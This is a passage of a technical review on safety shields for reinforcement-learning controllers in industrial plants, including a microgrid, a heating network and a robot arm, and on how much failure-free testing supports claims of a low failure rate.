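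The method also requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, because no amount of data can prove that an unseen one never happens. The alternative is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If an action has always led to the same outcome, it takes about 3,700 observations to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, another outcome with a probability of at least one in a thousand. Ruling out an outcome with a probability of at least one in a million takes about 3.7 million.

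Finally, the true probabilities must stay inside the intervals. Data from before a pump wore out are a poor guide to how the plant behaves afterwards, and using more of them makes the problem worse, because the intervals narrow around values that no longer apply.

### Shields that become less cautious

A shield that has to cover many possible plants is cautious, and most of that caution is unnecessary in any particular plant. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with wide bounds on the unknown quantities and narrow them as measurements arrive. An expert writes the equations with the unknown quantities as parameters, and a theorem prover, with some help from the expert, proves that the shield is safe for all values within the bounds.

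Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. At speed v and braking rate b, it needs a distance of

v² / (2b).

A train travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within 200 metres. If the shield can rely on a braking rate of only 0.5, it has to reserve 400 metres. Once measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 0.8, the shield can reduce the reserve to 250 metres. The proof holds at each step because it applies to any true lower bound on the braking rate.

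Because the measurements contain noise, each new bound has a small probability of being false. The designer sets a limit on the total probability, and each new bound uses up part of it. Once the limit is reached, the bounds no longer change. The program that decides when to compute a bound must not have access to the measured values beforehand, since it could then select measurements that happen to look favourable. For the same reason, it may not reuse a measurement in a later step.

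Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated case studies and counted crashes with and without a shield. In the first, a train carried goods up and down one hill. In the second, a train ran on many tracks of unknown slope. In the third, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge across a river at night. In the fourth, an aircraft had to avoid another that might not follow the standard avoidance rules.

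| Setting | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

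Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes during or after training. The adaptive bounds recovered much of the return lost with fixed bounds, and they made the task at the river possible. The shield added at most 15 per cent to the training time.

The guarantee holds only in what Feng and colleagues call compatible environments, where the plant obeys equations of the form that the expert wrote down, the unknown quantities start within their bounds, and the measurement noise follows the stated distribution. The simulated environments met these requirements, so the case studies show that the shields can cope with unknown values in known equations, which most shields cannot do. They do not show that the shields can cope with wrong equations.

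An adaptive shield of this kind is also unsuited to a plant whose performance degrades. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one, which is correct as long as the unknown quantity stays constant. If wear lowers the braking rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the shield still reserves 250 metres, but the train needs 333. In the study with varied tracks, the bounds returned to their cautious starting values at the beginning of each episode. An operator could reset them in the same way, for instance after maintenance, but would have to do so before the change became dangerous.

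### What protects the plant while the shield learns

A shield could learn the new dynamics, as the agent does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts without a model and builds one from the agent's experience during training. The shield can treat two situations as the same state if the same long sequence of actions and results has followed both. This lets it block some harmful actions before the agent has tried them.

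Waga and colleagues treat an action as safe if the agent has never tried it in a given state, because a cautious shield that blocked all such actions would prevent the agent from learning anything.

The shield reduced the number of episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven test environments, by about 77 per cent in a car-racing task. In a 5 × 5 grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the number fell by only about 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623 on average. These results are good for a method that needs no prior knowledge, but no plant operator could accept thousands of undesired episodes. A proof shows that training becomes safe in the limit, once the learned model covers the real system. The proof also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent's and the environment's actions are fixed, and the experimenters removed other randomness from their tests.

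Some claims that a shield copes with a changed environment are only about performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their shield is robust to differences between simulation and reality in grid worlds, without further training. The shield simulates several steps ahead to find which safe action will bring the most reward. It uses a separate model to decide which actions are safe, and the safety proof requires this model to have exactly the same transitions as the real environment and a fallback controller to be already safe there. The shield can help an agent find a better route after a change, but the proof does not cover a change that the safety model leaves out.

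The program in the Fear Field experiment needed 1,000 samples before it could retrain its network. Collecting them would take about 17 minutes at one sample per second, or about 17 hours in a slow process with one sample per minute. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues criticise an earlier method because its developers compute a new shield for a changed environment without examining what happens to the agent in the meantime. A digital twin, a simulator of the plant that is kept up to date with sensor readings, could shorten the wait, but the shield would then depend on the twin's accuracy, a problem that also arises in the microgrid test in the next section.

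During the wait, a backup policy that does not rely on the failed part of the model can protect the plant. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues describe a system for uncrewed aircraft that switches off the rotors and opens a parachute when the aircraft leaves a safe region. They count this crude response as a drawback, but a parachute also works under a much wider range of flight conditions than a controller tuned to one model. A waterworks has no equivalent because it cannot simply stop.

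A backup policy also has to take over in time. Suppose the pipe to the basic tank can deliver at most 5 litres per step, although the valve normally lets in 2. If the pressure rises without warning, the level can rise by 4 litres before the shield receives a reading that contradicts its model. To be safe in that first step, the shield must always forbid opening the valve above 96 litres. A worst-case shield that assumes an inflow of up to 5 litres would apply the same rule. With the worn valve, which must stay open for three steps, the limit is 88 litres for both shields.

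Detecting the change therefore does not preserve any capacity in the tank. Detection helps only if the operator can still act after the first wrong prediction, for example by slowing a vehicle or closing a second valve. Until then, the plant needs either a shield model that already includes the change or protection that does not use the model, such as a float switch that shuts a separate inlet valve when the water reaches it.

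## What tests closer to industry have found

A test comes closer to industry when researchers replace part of the simulator with real data or equipment, such as recorded power demand, recorded human movement or a working heating system. The studies below replace different parts, so they test different assumptions about moving from simulator to plant.

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) describes a shielded agent that ran a simulated village power grid, using real records of demand and wind. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that controlled the real heating network of a research factory. An older study by Thumm and Althoff used a simulated robot arm and a recording of a person.

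| Work | Real | Simulated | Safeguard | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nekoei and colleagues | One year of demand and wind data | All equipment and sensors | Shields on three levels | Engineers can compute a shield for a system of industrial complexity |
| Lademann and colleagues | The whole heating network, for three days | Training, and a comparison over 90 days | Return to the old controller after a limit is crossed | The simulator matches the plant |
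| Thumm and Althoff | A recording of one person's movements | Robot and sensors | Shield that stops the robot | The model of human movement is wide enough |

In each case, the group that developed or deployed the system also reported the result.

### A village power grid

The microgrid study involved Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the research institute of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power utility. A remote microgrid is a small power system that is not connected to the main grid, so it cannot import power during a shortage. The simulated village draws 180 to 540 kilowatts (kW), and 320 on average. The agent has to meet this demand every minute while saving fuel and sparing the battery.

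| Part | Capacity | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Up to 400 kW, depending on the wind | None |
| Battery | 600 kW, 672 kilowatt-hours (kWh) | Charge between 10 and 90 per cent, or down to 5 per cent in an emergency |
| Each of two fuel generators | 400 kW, or 440 kW in an emergency | Warm-up of 3 minutes at 100 kW; cool-down of 5 minutes without output; at least 30 minutes of running time; at least 120 kW when running normally; average over 48 hours of operation at most 70 per cent of 400 kW |
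| Both generators together | | The second runs only if the first does; both run at the same percentage of capacity |
| Whole grid | | Supply equals demand at every step |

Nekoei and colleagues assign each rule to a shield that covers exactly the devices the rule concerns. Two shields may overlap only if one contains the other. This produces three levels of shields. The bottom level has a separate shield for each of the two generators. The middle level has one shield for both generators together, one for the battery and one for the turbine. The turbine's shield passes commands on unchanged. The top level has a single shield that covers the whole grid.

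The agent sends only two commands. One starts or stops a generator, or leaves both generators as they are, and the other sets the battery's power. The top shield turns these into commands for every device. It follows the agent's battery setting where possible, uses wind before fuel and has the generators supply the rest. If supply and demand still differ, it corrects the battery setting. It is a shield in the full sense because it replaces actions based on a model's predictions.

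The hierarchy avoids the error seen with the two tanks that shared a supply, where each shield worked as if the supply were always available. The top shield simulates how the lower shields would respond before it sends a command, so its prediction includes limits such as the 48-hour average.

The hierarchy also keeps the computation small. The state includes each generator's output for every minute of the past 48 hours, which is 5,760 numbers for the pair. No program could search a grid with that many dimensions, so the shields run simple checks on known equations instead. A full step, including the predictions, takes less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor. Higher-level shields contain copies of the lower-level models, so the number of copies could grow exponentially with the number of levels, but Nekoei and colleagues expect real systems to need only a few levels.

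### Predicting nine minutes ahead

Most of these shields apply a fixed limit or a simple sequence of permitted steps. The top level also has a recovery shield that uses model predictive shielding. This shield is needed because a generator that receives a stop command has to cool down for five minutes and warm up for three before it can supply full power again. A stop that looks harmless can therefore cause a shortage several minutes later.

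Before the recovery shield passes on a generator command, it simulates the next nine minutes with a backup policy that orders a start at every later step. It does so under two scenarios:

- Demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its historical minimum, both at the fastest rate on record, while the agent discharges the battery as hard as it can. The battery and generators may use their emergency reserves.
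- Demand and wind stay constant, but the reserves are unavailable.

If either simulation predicts a shortage, the shield changes the command to the nearest safer one, from "stop" to "leave as is" or from "leave as is" to "start". The shield does not use the forecasts that the agent receives, so a bad forecast cannot invalidate the guarantee.

In a rough calculation for the first scenario, the last running generator receives a stop command just as demand jumps to 540 kW and the wind drops to nothing. The battery has to supply 540 kW for five minutes and 440 kW for the next three, a total of 67 kWh. With the 5 per cent loss in discharging, this uses about 71 kWh of stored energy, or 10.5 per cent of the battery's capacity. Since the charge may not fall below 5 per cent, the shield could allow the stop only above roughly 16 per cent. The real rule is somewhat less strict, because demand and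 wind change gradually in the simulation.

### A hundred days without a violation

The agents trained on 100,000 one-minute steps, or about 69 days, with ten random seeds and three weights for battery wear. Nekoei and colleagues then tested them on the first ten days of each month from February to November, and found no rule violations with the shields in place.

The agents used 24 per cent less fuel than a copy of a control policy now in industrial use, with similar battery wear. That policy always keeps one generator running and starts the second when the first has been near its limit for five minutes. An agent that chose actions at random under the same shields performed poorly, so the saving came from learning and not from the shields alone. This is a much better result than the hopping robot's, where the backup policy did everything.

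The figure for battery wear is less certain than the one for fuel. The wear formula uses arbitrary units and constants from earlier research, and Nekoei and colleagues write that it would need calibrating against a real battery before deployment.

They also removed the recovery shield to find out whether the test days contained any danger. Without it, two simple policies that tried to save fuel or spare the battery caused shortages, and learning agents penalized for each shortage occasionally did too. But another learning method, which adjusts its penalties automatically during training, avoided shortages without the recovery shield, although it burned more fuel. The absence of shortages on these days therefore doesn't show whether a system has a shield with a guarantee or an agent that has merely learned to be careful.

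In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, penalising the agent for triggering the shield improved learning, but in the microgrid the same kind of penalty made the agent keep generators running longer and reduced performance. Whether penalising interventions helps seems to depend on the system, so a result from a small benchmark may be wrong for a larger system.

### Where the worst case came from

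The recovery shield's guarantee depends on four historical extremes: the highest demand, the lowest wind, the fastest rise in demand and the fastest fall in wind. The paper does not state which records these come from. It describes only one year of data, and the test days apparently fall within that year.

If the extremes come from a record that includes the test days, the test cannot challenge them. Let δₜ be the demand at minute t, and let R be the set of recorded minutes. The fastest recorded rise is

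v = max over t in R of (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ),

so no minute in R can have a rise greater than v. The same reasoning applies to the other extremes. The shield would then have received its limits from the very data used to test it, just as the quadrotor's shield received its disturbance bound from the simulator. A proper check would take the extremes from one period and the test days from another.

The agent may also have trained on weather from the test days, because training episodes started at random times during the year and the paper mentions no rule excluding those days. Any overlap would affect the fuel saving more than the safety result, because an agent may do better on weather it has already seen.

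A single year is also a short record for finding extremes. If the years are independent and statistically alike, the second year has an even chance of containing a faster rise in demand than any in the first. After ten years of data, the next year still has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new maximum. The lowest wind power is an exception, because the recorded minimum is already zero. The test days also leave out December and January, which are likely to be among the most demanding months in a cold climate.

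A faster rise in demand than any on record would not necessarily cause a shortage. The shield assumes that several bad events coincide, and a faster rise matters only if a generator is unavailable and the battery is low. The plant also has enough capacity in the long run, since two 400 kW generators running at 70 per cent supply 560 kW, slightly more than the highest recorded demand. But the margin is narrower than these figures suggest. The worst-case scenario already counts the emergency reserves as available, so no further reserve is left if an event exceeds the scenario at a bad moment.

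The extremes are easy to improve. An operator with longer records could use those, or could calculate a physical limit on demand by adding up the largest loads that might switch on together. Either would give a better-supported bound than the observed maximum, but would probably increase fuel use.

### A digital twin that always knows the true state

In the microgrid experiment, each shield contained a digital twin whose estimate of the current state was always exact. Nekoei and colleagues call this realistic because precise sensors exist for batteries, generators and wind turbines.

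That is plausible for a generator's output, which a meter can measure directly, but less so for the battery's charge, which controllers usually have to infer from current and voltage. Suppose the twin shows 16 per cent when the true charge is 11 per cent. The shield may then allow the last generator to stop, as in the calculation above, though the battery has about 40 kWh left above its emergency limit and may need 71. The battery would then have to break that limit or leave the village short of power.

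The simulated equipment also never fails. The model gives each generator four modes (off, warming up, on and cooling down), but none for failing to start. If the first generator failed to start when the battery was at 16 per cent charge, with average demand and no wind, the battery could supply the village for about 13 minutes. The second generator might not help, because the shield's rule forbids it to run while the first is off. An operator or another control system would have to override that rule.

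Unlike the current policy, the agent can switch off both generators. This saves fuel, because a running generator burns at least 40 litres an hour under normal operation. The paper does not break down the saving. If much of it comes from hours with both generators off, the agent depends more on successful starts than the current policy does, and the added risk would not appear in a simulator without failed starts.

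Nekoei and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes accurate digital twins and correct shields. They say that if a twin is imperfect, the shields can use conservative bounds or worst-case assumptions, as the recovery shield already does. This response does not appear in the earlier preprint by Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2025).

The reply is right that a shield can allow for error. If the charge reading may be wrong by 5 percentage points, the shield can raise the lower limit and cut the upper limit by that much, which shrinks the normal range from 80 to 70 points. But the recovery shield demonstrates bounds only for demand and wind. The experiment includes no error in the twin, so it does not show how large a bound on that error would have to be or how much of the 24 per cent saving would remain.

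Engineers can also monitor the twin itself. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a shield for an agent that keeps changing the configuration of an industrial control network to hinder attackers. The shield checks the twin against the sensors and the conservation of mass. One rule detects when the twin and the sensors agree but the quantities of material do not add up, and another detects when the twin and the sensors abruptly differ but the quantities still add up. When the shield rejects an action, the network keeps its current configuration, which is a much easier fallback than restarting a generator.

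Such checks have blind spots. Neither rule would detect the late gauge in the earlier tank example while the tank was filling.

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, use a single shield that projects unsafe actions onto the safe set so that a microgrid can survive being cut off from the main grid. They demonstrated it on a residential case with real-world measurements. Nekoei and colleagues accept that this shield did not significantly impair performance, but regard it as an example of how hard it is to satisfy every rule with one design.

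### A real heating network

The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has an energy system that researchers can use for experiments. Lademann and colleagues studied its high-temperature heating network, in which two combined heat and power units, which also generate electricity, and a gas boiler supply heat for production and the building. One storage tank can be charged and discharged on command, and a second, the buffer, separates the heat producers from the consumers.

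The network should deliver water at 70 °C during production and 55 °C when it only heats the building. For safety, the middle of the buffer must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production and between 40 and 85 °C otherwise. Every three minutes, the agent chooses one of three settings for each of the four controllable devices. It replaces only the supervisory controller, so the local controls for pumps and valves remain active.

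If the buffer temperature leaves its permitted range, the automation system returns control to the old rule-based controller until the temperature recovers. This safeguard is sensible, but it acts after a violation and predicts nothing, so it is not a shield in the sense used here. It suits a heating network, where a slightly cold buffer does no immediate damage, but it would be useless against an overflow or a collision unless the trigger were well inside the safe range. Its advantage is that it does not depend on a model of the plant, so an error in the simulator cannot disable it.

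A second safeguard, closer to a shield, removes any action that would switch off a combined heat and power unit within three hours of its start. The rule protects the unit from wear and needs only a timer.

The agent trained in a simulator that engineers had built and calibrated with measurements. Over two days of validation, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas differed from the measured totals by 6 and 5 per cent respectively. Several calibrated parameters reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggested that the model or the measurements contained an error that calibration had not resolved.

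| Measure | Old controller, simulated | Agent, simulated | Old controller, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation from target temperature, kelvin | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average runtime of the heat and power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

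In simulation, the agent beat the old controller on every measure except runtime, where longer is better. In the real network, it beat the old controller only on emissions. Its deviation from the target temperature was almost four times what the simulator had predicted.

The simulator's figure for the old controller's temperature deviation was correct, at 1.1 kelvin in both settings. The learning agent, however, behaved unusually. It kept the storage tank active all the time, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. A model can therefore look accurate under the existing controller and still be wrong for a learning agent, which may drive the plant into conditions that the old controller avoids. The same risk applies to a shield model that is checked only against past operation.

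Lademann and colleagues attribute the agent's odd strategy to three causes: it received no forecasts, the weights in its reward may have favoured short-term results, and the discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards. The agent followed the same strategy in simulation, so these causes explain why it failed to exploit changes in electricity prices, but not the larger temperature deviation, which they attribute to the simulator.

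Each storage tank also has only three thermometers, which can't show exactly how much heat is stored because the water forms layers of different temperatures. Lademann and colleagues note that ordinary industrial systems usually have fewer sensors than this factory. The exact state estimate in the microgrid study therefore looks optimistic, although batteries and hot-water tanks pose different measurement problems.

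A deviation of 3.5 kelvin from a target of 70 °C still leaves the water in the heating network far above the lower safety limit, and Lademann and colleagues describe the agent's operation as stable. They do not report how often the fallback took over, so the test provides little information about the safeguard. The test is mainly useful as a direct comparison between simulator and plant. A shield that predicted temperatures with the same simulator would have needed a margin for an error of several kelvin, and an average deviation is not enough to determine the size of that margin.

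The comparison also has limits. The real runs lasted three days for each controller, compared with 90 in simulation, and began with different tank temperatures. The experimenters controlled heat demand and operating mode, and they chose this network partly because the weather hardly affects it. Lademann and colleagues stress that they studied one system in a research factory, and they expect further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in commercial plants.

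The Darmstadt group published its data in *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (2026), which includes results from real and simulated runs and records of demand, prices and operating modes from August 2024 to December 2025.

### A robot arm beside a person

Thumm and Althoff's shield guards against a hazard that changes much faster than water temperature. The agent chooses a new target for the robot's joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the movement every 4 milliseconds. Each check takes half a millisecond on average.

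With random goals, the shielded agent succeeded in about 65 per cent of episodes by the end of training, and the agent without a shield did no better. The shielded agent ran out of time in about 25 per cent of episodes, and its other failures were the contacts with the stationary robot described earlier. Thumm and Althoff examined the failures by hand and found that in most of them the person was blocking the way to the goal. The success rate therefore reflects the difficulty of the task more than the shield's effect on performance.

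In a second experiment, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The agent without a shield collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent learned to move around the person. Because a collision ended the episode, preventing collisions also gave the agent more experience of the rest of the task.

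The recording tested the shield's assumed limit on how fast human joints move, but no sensors were tested, because the simulator supplied the person's position. The proof requires a system that measures the position of every joint within a known error, such as motion-capture cameras. The proof also assumes that the robot follows its planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff cite a method that allows for deviations.

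These assumptions matter at short distances. With the braking limits in the experiment, a joint at full speed needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a person moving at 2 metres per second covers about 45 centimetres. If the cameras delivered each position a tenth of a second late, the shield would have to allow for another 20 centimetres. Light curtains, which detect when somebody crosses a boundary, could replace the cameras, but the robot would then have to move more cautiously. Shields tested on physical legged robots had to deal with similar delays, though they protected the robot and nearby objects without a proof of safety.

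### Learning on live equipment

The agent in the heating network had finished training before it took control, which avoided the risks of exploring on live equipment. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), including researchers from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the engineering company ABB, tested several ways of managing energy. They conclude that, under one condition, a safety layer called OptLayerPolicy allows an agent to train safely in the real world.

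The conditions for a shield to work correctly can be demanding. An earlier shield, OptLayer, uses projection to make actions satisfy a set of constraints, which serve as its shield model. Thumm and Althoff point out that it is correct only if the optimisation program finds an exact solution in the available time and the constraints hold precisely.

Ruddick and colleagues also report that a controller that planned ahead with a model had errors because it relied on accurate data from several sources. A simulator that supplies every value correctly and on time would not expose such errors, and a predictive shield that depends on the same data could have them too.

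Lademann and colleagues say there have been very few real deployments of reinforcement learning in industrial energy systems. They cite another trial at the same research factory, and work on building climate control and industrial batteries, which they consider less complex. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) argues that good performance in simulation rarely leads to production use in safety-critical processes because operators lack criteria for deciding when a controller is safe enough. It proposes a statistical check on the trained controller before deployment, with a conventional controller as the alternative. The check accepts or rejects the controller as a whole, so it differs from a shield, which checks each action. It is meant to bound the risk from a limited number of tests, which requires knowing how much risk could remain after a given number of runs without failure.

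## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

A record without violations cannot prove that the violation rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. Suppose that n independent trials each carry the same probability p of a violation. The probability that all of them pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

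(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For a thousand clean episodes, the limit is 0.3 per cent. A shield that lets through three violations in every thousand episodes would still pass such a test about one time in twenty.

The microgrid agents ran for a hundred test days without a violation. If each day counts as an independent trial, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3 per cent per day, which would allow about eleven days with a violation every year. The limit is higher in practice because the test days came in blocks of ten consecutive days with related weather. Training agents with more random seeds does not lower it much, because they were all tested on the same hundred days.

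### From trials to operating hours

A waterworks has no episodes, so its operator needs a violation rate per hour or per year. A shield that decides once a second makes 31.5 million decisions a year. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, the shield would allow about 31 violations a year, or one every twelve days.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). The level depends on the probability that a function fails when called upon if the function is rarely needed, and on the number of dangerous failures per hour if it operates often or continuously. A poster by the supplier PR electronics puts the boundary between the two at once a year. A shield checks every action, so its level depends on dangerous failures per hour.

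| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed for the upper end of the band | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years |

The hours of failure-free testing needed for 95 per cent confidence come from Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, sets 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest target failure rate for any single system that operates continuously. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

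If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below the SIL 2 maximum of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes about 3 million hours of failure-free testing, or 342 years. Confidence of 99 per cent would take 4.6 million hours, or 525 years. At one decision per second, the shield with a risk of one in a million per decision has a failure rate of 0.0036 per hour, which is 360 times the maximum for SIL 1, the lowest level.

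Even a large physical test is small on this scale. In *Robust Multi-Modal Policies for Industrial Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Luo, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm tried to push plugs into sockets about 13,000 times and succeeded in 99.8 per cent of the trials. The researchers counted completed insertions, not safety violations, and published around 50 hours of robot operation. Fifty hours without a violation would give an upper limit of 0.06 violations per hour, 6,000 times the upper end of the SIL 1 range. Demonstrating 99.999 per cent success, which the researchers left to future work, would take about 300,000 insertions without a failure.

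### Parallel units and a single failure

Hours on identical units add up if the units fail independently. Ten units would complete the 3 million hours in 34 years, 342 units in one year and 1,000 units in 125 days. A manufacturer with thousands of installed pumps could collect that many hours, but the owner of a single reactor could not. Ten tanks on one water main provide less evidence than ten tanks in different towns, because a pressure surge reaches all ten at once.

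If one failure occurs, the operator has to use the probability of at most one failure, e^(−λT)(1 + λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 4.74.

| Failures in the test | Hours needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 542 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 719 years |

An operator who planned for 3 million hours and had one failure can claim only a failure rate below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Extending the test to 4.7 million hours after that failure would give the shield a second chance to pass, raising the probability that a shield with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ passes from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The operator therefore has to choose the stopping rule before the test begins.

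### Which hours count

Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to enter their operating hours into the formula and read off a safety integrity level. They consider this generally invalid because most operating records do not meet the formula's conditions.

One condition is that the trials are independent. Repeated runs of a fixed policy from the same start in a deterministic simulator count as a single trial. If software stores earlier inputs, its decisions may not be independent either, because one can affect the next. For an operating system, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial. A function that returns to the same initial state after each use is much easier to test. The basic tank's shield does this because it stores nothing. A shield with a risk budget resets only with each episode, and a shield that keeps updating its model never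 resets.

The test inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical", not just similar, and give the example of software with a maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches the software into this mode, in which it stops performing its normal function. The operating records contain no such combination because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If the combination occasionally arises at a new site, the software will fail there, even though the inputs match the records in every other respect.

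Unrecorded influences can be just as misleading. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Finally, the operator must detect every failure. If the overflow record comes from the same gauge that the shield uses, a faulty gauge can cause an overflow and also keep it out of the record. The test needs a separate sensor, such as one in the overflow pipe.

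### When the count starts again

After a failure, engineers will want to repair the shield, but the repaired shield is a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily worse than the old one. For a safety-critical system, they see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to operate the system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

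Retraining the agent also resets the count, even if the shield stays the same, because the agent helps determine which states the shield encounters. Unlike a worst-case proof, which holds for any agent, a test record applies only to the agent tested. Suppose the supply pressure has risen, so the basic tank's shield wrongly allows the valve to open at 99 litres. An agent that keeps the level near 50 litres could run for years without revealing the error. If it were retrained with a reward for a full tank, the tank would overflow the first time the agent tried to fill it. An agent that keeps learning during operation keeps changing the test conditions.

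Changing the plant has the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is always specific to its environment. They cite operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly between sites, and say that nobody knows how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A new pump or a different supplier can therefore invalidate the evidence from years of failure-free operation. Wear also changes the plant. A 342-year test on one unit is impossible in principle as well as in practice, because the plant would wear out long before the end and its failure rate could not stay constant.

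### The argument that testing cannot show very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini's paper and another from the same year made the classic case against relying on tests alone. Both considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour in civil aircraft. This limit is less extreme than it looks because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, it implies a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years.

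Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's earlier beliefs with new data. If the observer starts without any knowledge of the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting a year. To have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failure. With this starting assumption, the Bayesian 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is 3/t₀, the same as the frequentist limit.

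An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a strong conclusion after less testing, but most of that conclusion then comes from the beliefs. In another calculation by Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to conclude, after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has an even chance of running for 10⁶ hours without failure. The observer must essentially believe this before the test starts.

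Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate that if a system's probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, which meets the aviation requirement, testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that, because of the cost, testers can rarely use more than ten units.

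Butler and Finelli also examine reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from the times between earlier failures as engineers remove the faults. The models help little because engineers find the frequent faults first and take ever longer to find the rest. They extend the trend for six test programs to the failure rate required in aviation and estimate that finding the last fault that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

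Testing with inputs supplied faster than in normal operation is more promising for slow processes. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in 0.1 seconds, Butler and Finelli calculate a test time of 1.3 years for the same requirement. They caution that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking outputs for correctness also takes time.

Many industrial processes are slow in this sense. The microgrid's shields act once a minute and take less than 0.05 seconds to compute each step, so a single processor could simulate 3 million hours of operation in about 104 days. That would test the software thoroughly but not the plant, because water and heat cannot be made to move a thousand times faster.

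### Evidence from outside the test

The 1993 argument concerns very low failure rates with tests as the only evidence, so it does not rule out statistical claims about more modest targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In a year, 34 identical units would supply the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1.

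IEC 61508 does not rely on tests alone. The draft accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which include design mistakes. But it still lets a developer claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements, which cover the whole life of the system. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because the software inherits a reliability target that the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate it meets. They know of very few cases in which developers have adequately demonstrated this.

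**Prior evidence.** Earlier successes with the same method do little by themselves to support a safety claim. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent, far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million hours.

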